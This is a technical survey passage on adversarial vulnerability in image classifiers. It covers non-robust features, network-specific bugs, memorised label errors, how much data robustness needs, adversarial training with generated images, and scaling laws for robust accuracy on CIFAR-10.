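*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) makes the best-known case that the data are a source of adversarial vulnerability. It attributes much of the vulnerability to non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help predict an image's class. More photographs would not remove this vulnerability, because the patterns would predict the class in the new photographs too.

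### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over natural inputs. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if it still points to the correct class after the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

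$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, which means that an attacker can turn the feature against the correct label.

In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, and the scaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95. Shifting every value by 0.06 lowers the strong feature's usefulness to 0.84 but the average's to −0.95, so the average is a useful but non-robust feature.

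### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They could not edit features directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to bring the network's response to it close to its response to $x$:

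$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

Here $g$ gives the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The rebuilt image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so whatever remained of it in $x_r$ could not help predict the label. In principle, only the features that the robust network computes stayed useful.

They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

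| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to filter the images, so the images did not just encode that network's weights. In a later reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude that no standard component of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, produces fragile networks on every dataset.

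But the robustness is limited. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At the usual 8/255, its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, and the adversarially trained network's fell to 61.6%.

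Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to overfitting and to the difference between rebuilt and real images. Their network's robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on real ones. Crawford and colleagues found a further reason when they used the network trained on rebuilt images as the filter for a second generation of images. These looked like the random images they started from, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. The network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images were made with a robust network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again.

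The rebuilt images also combine a change of data with the effect of a different training objective, because an adversarially trained network determined which features they kept.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the non-robust features had a true connection to the label. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to push every training image towards a target class, and labelled the result as that class. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". To a person, both training sets look like normal photographs with wrong labels.

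New networks trained on these sets nevertheless classified clean, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising, because a network could fit all those labels by recognising the visible object and answering with the next class on the list. Such a network would label a clean image of a dog as a frog and get almost every test image wrong. Instead, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class for 43.7% of clean images and the next class for only 16.2%. The test images contain no perturbations, so the network must have learned something from the faint perturbations in its training images that also helps it classify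 clean ones.

This would not happen if perturbations only exploited a quirk of the first network. Suppose the first network gave a large weight to a combination of pixels unrelated to the class in natural images. An attacker could use that combination, and a second network could learn it from the perturbed images, but it would not help the second network classify clean images.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning by making the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image is altered slightly. A new network trained on the next-class version then classified only 5.8% of images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. Without a faint but strongly predictive pattern to learn from, it relied on the visible objects.

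The random version is weaker evidence, because robust features can leak into it. Take a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random makes the feature uncorrelated with them, but an attack towards "cat" might then raise it by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" might lower it by 0.1. A network can learn this small correlation and use it to classify clean images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with the random targets. With next-class targets, the model reached 6.8%, which is below chance. In that version, the robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong label, so leakage cannot explain the accuracy on clean images of networks trained on it.

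The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that classified clean images most accurately after this training were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Networks that learn the same faint patterns therefore seem to be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples.

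### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling result; the disagreement was about how to interpret it.

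In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. An attack on a network $f$ normally lowers the loss for the target class $t$. Nakkiran added a second term, computed on ten networks $f_i$ that had the same design and data but different random starting weights:

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

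The added term keeps the ten other networks predicting the correct label $y$, so the attack avoids any pattern that all of them use. The resulting examples also failed to fool networks outside the ten. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack.

| Attack used | Fools a newly trained network | After relabelling: correct class | After relabelling: next class |
|---|---|---|---|
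| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

All four attacks fooled their original target at least 98% of the time. But new networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned nothing useful about clean images and only learned to output the next class. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit peculiarities of a single trained network. The table also shows that new networks do not always rely more on faint patterns than on visible objects. With ordinary L-infinity PGD, the new network's predictions matched the objects more often.

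Nakkiran also gave an example of a network becoming fragile on data that seem to have no vulnerable direction. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values of −1 and 1, a simple linear classifier resists L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

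Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said their claim was that removing the bugs would leave the fragility that comes from useful features, not that adversarial examples are never bugs or that the dataset is the only cause. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since other networks also learn nothing from examples that don't fool them.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four copies of an attacked network from different random starts and measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes, and counted a perturbation as a bug if the ratio was close to zero. For successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was below 0.1 in 64.3% of cases at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2%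 at 8/255. The smallest attacks therefore rely mostly on quirks of one network, while attacks at 8/255, the usual budget, almost always change something that the copies also use.

Bugs and shared features respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared features harder to manipulate, which took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

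Crawford and colleagues count whatever transfers to the copies as a feature of the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training procedure. Frei and colleagues' theorem describes a perturbation that fools every network a given training procedure could produce, even though robust networks exist for the same data. Such a perturbation would transfer to the copies and be counted as a feature of the data, even though a different learner could avoid the weakness.

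### Other models, tasks and datasets

If non-robust features are a property of the data, they should help many kinds of learner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* using self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. They trained networks to match two altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. The training images had been rebuilt using either a robust or an ordinary network to filter their features. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representations.

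On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary supervised training on the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the accuracy of training on the original images. Training by matching altered copies gave only 7.4%, and training by removing noise gave 14.1%. With the robust images, these methods gave 88.0%, 77.5% and 86.1% of the original accuracy, respectively. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

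This is a hard test for faint patterns, though. In the non-robust images, the visible content comes from a random photograph and is unrelated to the label. Training without labels does little to make a network represent the faint pattern instead of the visible content, so the network's features may give a linear classifier little information about the label. This explains the poor scores even though the patterns remain predictive, but it also means that the patterns' usefulness depends on how the network was trained.

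In supervised learning, the relabelling result extends to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five medical datasets with random targets. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the targets were random, leakage of robust features may account for part of the tissue result.

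Mouton and colleagues also blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in other ways. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, while an adversarially trained network's fell from 76.1% to 45.8%. Networks trained only on non-robust features dropped to just above chance on most of the datasets. These features predict the class much less well when conditions differ from those in which the data were collected.

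*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared adversarial examples across 36 architectures and found that those made with adversarially trained networks fooled other networks more often than those made with normally trained ones. Adversarially trained networks rely less on non-robust features, so transfer may depend on changing any feature that other networks share, whether or not it is robust.

Features that are useful on average can also mislead a network on particular images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true of 4.3%. When they removed fine detail from that 4.3%, the ordinary network classified up to 31.8% of those images correctly, which they take as evidence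 that non-robust cues had been misleading it. Some of these corrections would occur even without misleading cues, because the network had got all the selected images wrong, and any change that alters its answers will correct a few.

In a more informative test, they transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image onto a correctly classified one. The model gave the new image the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. These cues work only in combination with the rest of the image.

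### Memorised label errors

Nakkiran's black and white squares example depended on wrong labels, which real datasets also contain. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that even a few wrong labels can make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples while its test accuracy stays high. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A classifier that did this and was correct everywhere else would have perfect test accuracy, but an attacker could make it fail by shifting an input onto a nearby mislabelled training point.

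Suppose natural inputs form 100 equally common clusters, each inside a ball of radius $r$ and each with one true class. If 1% of the training labels are wrong, 76,000 examples are enough to put at least one mislabelled example in every cluster with 95% probability. Because two points in the same ball are at most $2r$ apart, a perturbation of size at most $2r$ can then make any classifier that fits all the training labels misclassify any natural input, whatever its architecture. More data with the same error rate makes the problem worse, because the mislabelled points lie closer together.

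Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism with noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, some of which were mislabelled. The network fitted all the labels when the copies had enough pixel noise for it to tell them apart. Its test error could stay near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones.

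The evidence for CIFAR-10 is less direct. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images among the training images that adversarially trained networks failed to fit. An ordinarily trained network had fitted all of these mislabelled images. A ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of the training labels with ordinary training, 97.23% with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 86.03% at a budget of 1. Clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% and 81.62% at the two budgets. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this fall to rare but correctly labelled training images, such as those of an unusual kind of cat. Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some of these images, and then misclassify similar test images.

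The search covered only images that the robust networks had got wrong, so it does not show how many label errors those networks memorised. A test on handwritten digits suggests that they may have memorised most of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, about 9,000, and the adversarially trained network fitted all but 994 of them.

The theorem also cannot explain CIFAR-10's fragility by itself. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the closest training images with different labels were about seven times the usual L-infinity budget apart, so an attacker with that budget cannot turn a correctly labelled training image into a mislabelled one from the same true class. For memorised errors to matter, the network would have to be wrong in a wide region around each of them, and the theorem does not cover what networks predict between training points. Sanyal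 and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised errors would make them. Kindermans and Staats's curve network was also fragile even though all its labels were exact, so label errors are a possible but not a necessary cause of fragility.

### Finer labels

Correct labels can still leave out useful distinctions. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine labels, then added up the second network's outputs within each coarse class. The network trained on fine labels made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation size they tested.

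Sanyal and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with points in a plane. One class consists of small clusters around (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other of clusters around (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A straight line can separate the classes, but even the best one is only about 0.35 from each cluster's centre. A staircase-shaped boundary can stay 0.5 away. With two labels, an ordinary network can separate the classes without the staircase. When each cluster has its own label, the network also has to separate clusters within a class, and in their experiment this produced a more complicated boundary with wider margins. Adversarial training on the original two labels widened the margins even more.

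The CIFAR-100 result agrees with Li, Pan and colleagues' experiments with ten classes instead of two. In both cases, the finer labels also changed what the network had to learn to meet the training objective, so the improvement did not come from the data alone.

### Usefulness depends on the learner

Nakkiran objected that every dataset has non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same value on all natural inputs. The upright and tilted planes in the earlier example of data on a straight line are such a pair, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either.

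In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh describes another way to meet the definition of such a feature: combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that such mixtures can't explain the result of the relabelling experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on next-class labels would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. The experiment therefore shows that there are faint patterns that are predictive on their own, a more specific finding than the definition requires, though superposition offers a different account of where these patterns come from.

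A pattern that is predictive in its own right causes fragility only if the network relies on it. The averaged direction in Li, Pan and colleagues' clusters is highly predictive and easy to reverse, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature, but networks did not rely on it when they were trained with cluster labels or used Min and Vidal's activation function. Ilyas and colleagues also give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

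Editing a dataset can therefore show that a given learner would have been more robust if trained on different data, and that some of the patterns it uses hold beyond its training set. A learner trained on more photographs of the same kind would still benefit from using those patterns, so collecting more may not make it more robust. But the experiments do not show that every accurate learner must use these patterns. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues go further and argue that a dataset alone does not determine its features, which also depend on how the learner processes the input.

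## Experiments with more data and adversarial training

A simpler explanation for adversarial vulnerability than non-robust features is that datasets are too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. Yang and colleagues later found a similar gap between training and test accuracy. In ordinary training, a gap this large usually means there are too few examples.

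### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require far more data than clean accuracy. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and each input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g.$$

The learner has to estimate $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers with a typical size of 1. The noise $g$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise level $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise hides the signal in any single value.

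Suppose the learner sees one example and uses $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input from the positive class, the output $w \cdot x'$ averages $d$. Most of its random variation comes from multiplying the noise in the two inputs, which gives a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. If $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, this standard deviation is also proportional to $d$, so its ratio to the mean is the same in any dimension. One example gives 99% clean accuracy if the constant of proportionality in $\sigma$ is small enough.

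With one example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average magnitude of about $0.8\sigma$, so an attacker who may change each value by $\epsilon$ can lower the output by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$. The signal $d$ then survives the attack if roughly

$$n > 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2,$$

which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, a classifier trained on one example gets about 1 in 2,000 clean inputs wrong but 28% of attacked ones. With ten examples, it makes practically no errors on either.

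No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\theta$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50%. The examples provide an estimate $z$ of $\theta$, and given only this estimate, new inputs from the two classes are spread equally around $z$ and $-z$. If no entry of $z$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $z$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, so that the learner can't tell the classes apart. Someone who knew $\theta$ still could, so a robust and accurate classifier exists, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example, but the learner has too little data to find it.

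The amount of data needed also depends on the type of classifier. In another data model, every value is −1 or 1 and matches a template for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need a number of examples that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. A classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or 1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar thresholding layer substantially reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where the handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

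### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

More data may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. They proved that if a function with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ noisy examples more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise, at least

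$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ examples in any way takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

To see why, take a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and suppose the labels are random. Concentration of measure keeps the function close to its average on almost all inputs, so it can rarely be near +1 on one large group of examples and near −1 on another. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

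Bubeck and Sellke estimated how large a network needs to be for robustness on real datasets, though they call these estimates highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a much smaller "effective dimension", since images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. For ImageNet, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the adversarially trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

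A large network is necessary under these assumptions, but not sufficient. Adding hidden units made almost no difference to the fragile networks in Vardi and colleagues' experiments. The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, so stopping training earlier can avoid it. The proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without one for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they left open.

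### Adding photographs under two objectives

Labelling photographs is expensive, but much of adversarial training does not require labels. If an attack succeeds, either the network had already misclassified the original image or the perturbation changed its prediction. Checking for a changed prediction requires no label. Four groups independently used this idea in 2019, including Zhai, Cai and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*.

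Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images. They used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from the web, then trained a new network on both sets with TRADES. For comparison, they trained another network on the same images with the ordinary objective. The table combines their results with those of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. All the attacks have the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

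| Training images | Objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 more | ordinary | 96.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 more | TRADES | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The networks and attacks differ slightly between rows, but not enough to explain the pattern. More photographs did not improve robustness under the ordinary objective, but under TRADES they raised robust accuracy by 7 points and clean accuracy by 5. The first result matches the experiments with exact labels, where a million generated faces and 66 million curves were not enough to make networks robust.

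In standard training, each new photograph constrains the network's output only for that photograph. Other photographs almost never fall within its perturbation budget, so the outputs for images around it remain unconstrained. Adversarial training constrains the output for every image within the budget. But a large network can satisfy this constraint around 50,000 training images without learning a rule that also works around new ones. Adding more training images makes it harder to satisfy the constraint without learning such a rule.

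The Gaussian theorem explains why adversarial training falls short on test images better than it explains why ordinarily trained networks are fragile. In the theorem's model, the same simple averaging method becomes robust once it has enough examples, with no change of objective, but networks trained on photographs in the ordinary way do not improve like this.

Accurate labels for the additional images matter little. Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels of 531,000 additional house-number images in SVHN with a network's predictions. Using the true labels instead raised robust accuracy by at most one point. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) reached 32.5% robust accuracy with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the images had labels.

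Larger datasets do seem to help ordinary models against some other kinds of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured geometric masks, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the objects. These attacks did not use the models' gradients and had no perturbation budget. The share of successful attacks fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, or from 36% to 23% over the whole range. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so data alone may account for only part of this drop. The results don't show how the models would respond to small perturbations designed to fool them.

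### Generated images

Researchers later replaced web photographs with images from generative models, which can produce as many as needed. The table shows some of the main steps on RobustBench for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Its figures can be lower than those in the original papers because AutoAttack is a stronger test.

| Year | Images used in addition to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
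|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | none (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | unlabelled photographs (Uesato and colleagues) | 86.46% | 56.03% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
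| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also became larger and the training methods improved, so the table overstates the effect of data. The 2020 entry allows a closer comparison because the same design reached 57.14% without additional photographs.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied only the share of generated images in the training data. Without generated images, a vision transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

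The generators were trained on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench does not count their images as extra data. CIFAR-10's photographs therefore contained more information about robust classification than direct adversarial training had extracted from them. The generators' inductive bias helped fill in what lies between the photographs. The apparent shortage of data is thus partly a limitation of the classifier.

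In April 2026, the best result on the leaderboard was still the 73.71% from 2024. A modified version of that network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for their largest transformer, which the leaderboard doesn't list.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

The 73.71% network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They did 238 adversarial training runs, mostly with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by using three kinds of generator with different numbers of processing steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 when generated images have the same statistics as real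 ones and ranged from 1.65 to 35.54 across their datasets.

For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, they fitted the loss under attack as

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last term is the minimum loss, which a larger network or dataset cannot reduce, though better images can. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets left out of the fit. Robust accuracy is approximately $1.26 - 0.75L$.

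For 316 million parameters and 100 million images of the best quality, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which gives a robust accuracy of about 71%. Ten times as many images would add about 3 percentage points, and a network ten times as large about 2. Even with unlimited images and parameters, robust accuracy would reach only about 84% with this generator. With perfect images, the limit rises to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a different formula with a slightly higher floor, which would put the limit at about 87%.

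According to the law, the best way to use more computation is to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their data. With the same computation as the 2023 record holder, a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more.

Approaching the limit would take an enormous amount of computation. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, because it first has to generate attacks on the training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the law across almost nine orders of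 magnitude of computation. It also assumes the same training method and the same family of convolutional networks, and a different architecture could follow a different law.

### Images that also fool people

To find out why there might be a limit below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each one and rated their confidence. The three people also labelled the original images and were, on average, about 25 percentage points more accurate on those.

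The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

These invalid images account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error. The other 19 points come from images that people could still recognise, so most of the errors are genuine adversarial examples. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

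If people would also have recognised all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for the scaling law, which predicts a limit of about 90%. The support is weak because only three people took part, all members of the team, and the attack targeted the network rather than human vision. An attack on a more robust network would produce different images, and the share of invalid ones might change.

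### Clean accuracy and unfamiliar perturbations

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, but more data has reduced the loss. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 8 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The 2024 record holder has 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point below RobustBench's ordinary network, and Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reaches 95.76%. These comparisons are not like-for-like, because the best ordinary networks have close to 100% clean accuracy. But clean and robust accuracy often rose together as researchers added data, so much of the original loss was avoidable.

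More data do not always have this effect. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes settings where more training data lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models, and others where accuracy rises, falls and then rises again as data are added. The loss of accuracy can also be larger on harder tasks. In results collected in *Robust Alignment* (2026), a small network trained by one method has 81.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 52.1% and 24.3% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

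Adversarial training also gives limited protection against kinds of perturbation it did not include. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a small change to every value in an image but excludes a change of 0.5 to a single value. The excluded change has an L2 size of only 0.5, while the allowed change can reach 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Training only within this budget does not directly teach a network to resist the excluded change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard under several norms and found failures that the usual L-infinity test had missed.

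Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit with visible patterns. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs partly covered by semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with other shapes but not to masks in new colours, so the training had taught them to ignore particular colours more than to recognise an object behind a pattern. In a separate test with ten easily distinguished classes, six people identified more than 93% of masked images at every level of opacity.

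## Comparisons of training objectives and architectures

Extra photographs made CIFAR-10 networks robust to small perturbations only when the training objective changed too. Other researchers have kept the data fixed and changed parts of the learner, such as the loss or the architecture. Few of these comparisons change only one thing, and the other differences often explain part of the result.

### What cross-entropy leaves unused

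For a single example, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Any feature that raises $p$ lowers the loss, whether it is the outline of an animal or a faint pattern in the background. Once $p$ is close to 1, learning another feature can barely lower the loss on that example.

A linear model with two features and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows the effect. In every training example, the first feature equals the label $y = \pm 1$ and the second equals $0.1y$. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, so $w_2$ is always a tenth of $w_1$, and the second feature contributes 1% as much to the output as the first. Both features predict the label perfectly, but if an attacker reverses the sign of the first, the second contributes too little to correct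 the output. This vulnerability is partly due to gradient descent, since other weights would give an equally low loss.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of an image a classifier can ignore. They built an invertible network, whose output contains enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the output values are class scores, and the rest are not used for classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another, then ran the network backwards to compute the image that produces this combination. The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

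A network shows excessive invariance when the content of an input changes but the network's answer does not. If there is no limit on the size of the change, this is the same fault as ordinary adversarial vulnerability, and only the attacker's starting point differs. For example, a picture of a dog that a network labels "ship" shows excessive sensitivity if the attacker started from a correctly classified picture of a dog, and excessive invariance if the attacker started from a picture of a ship.

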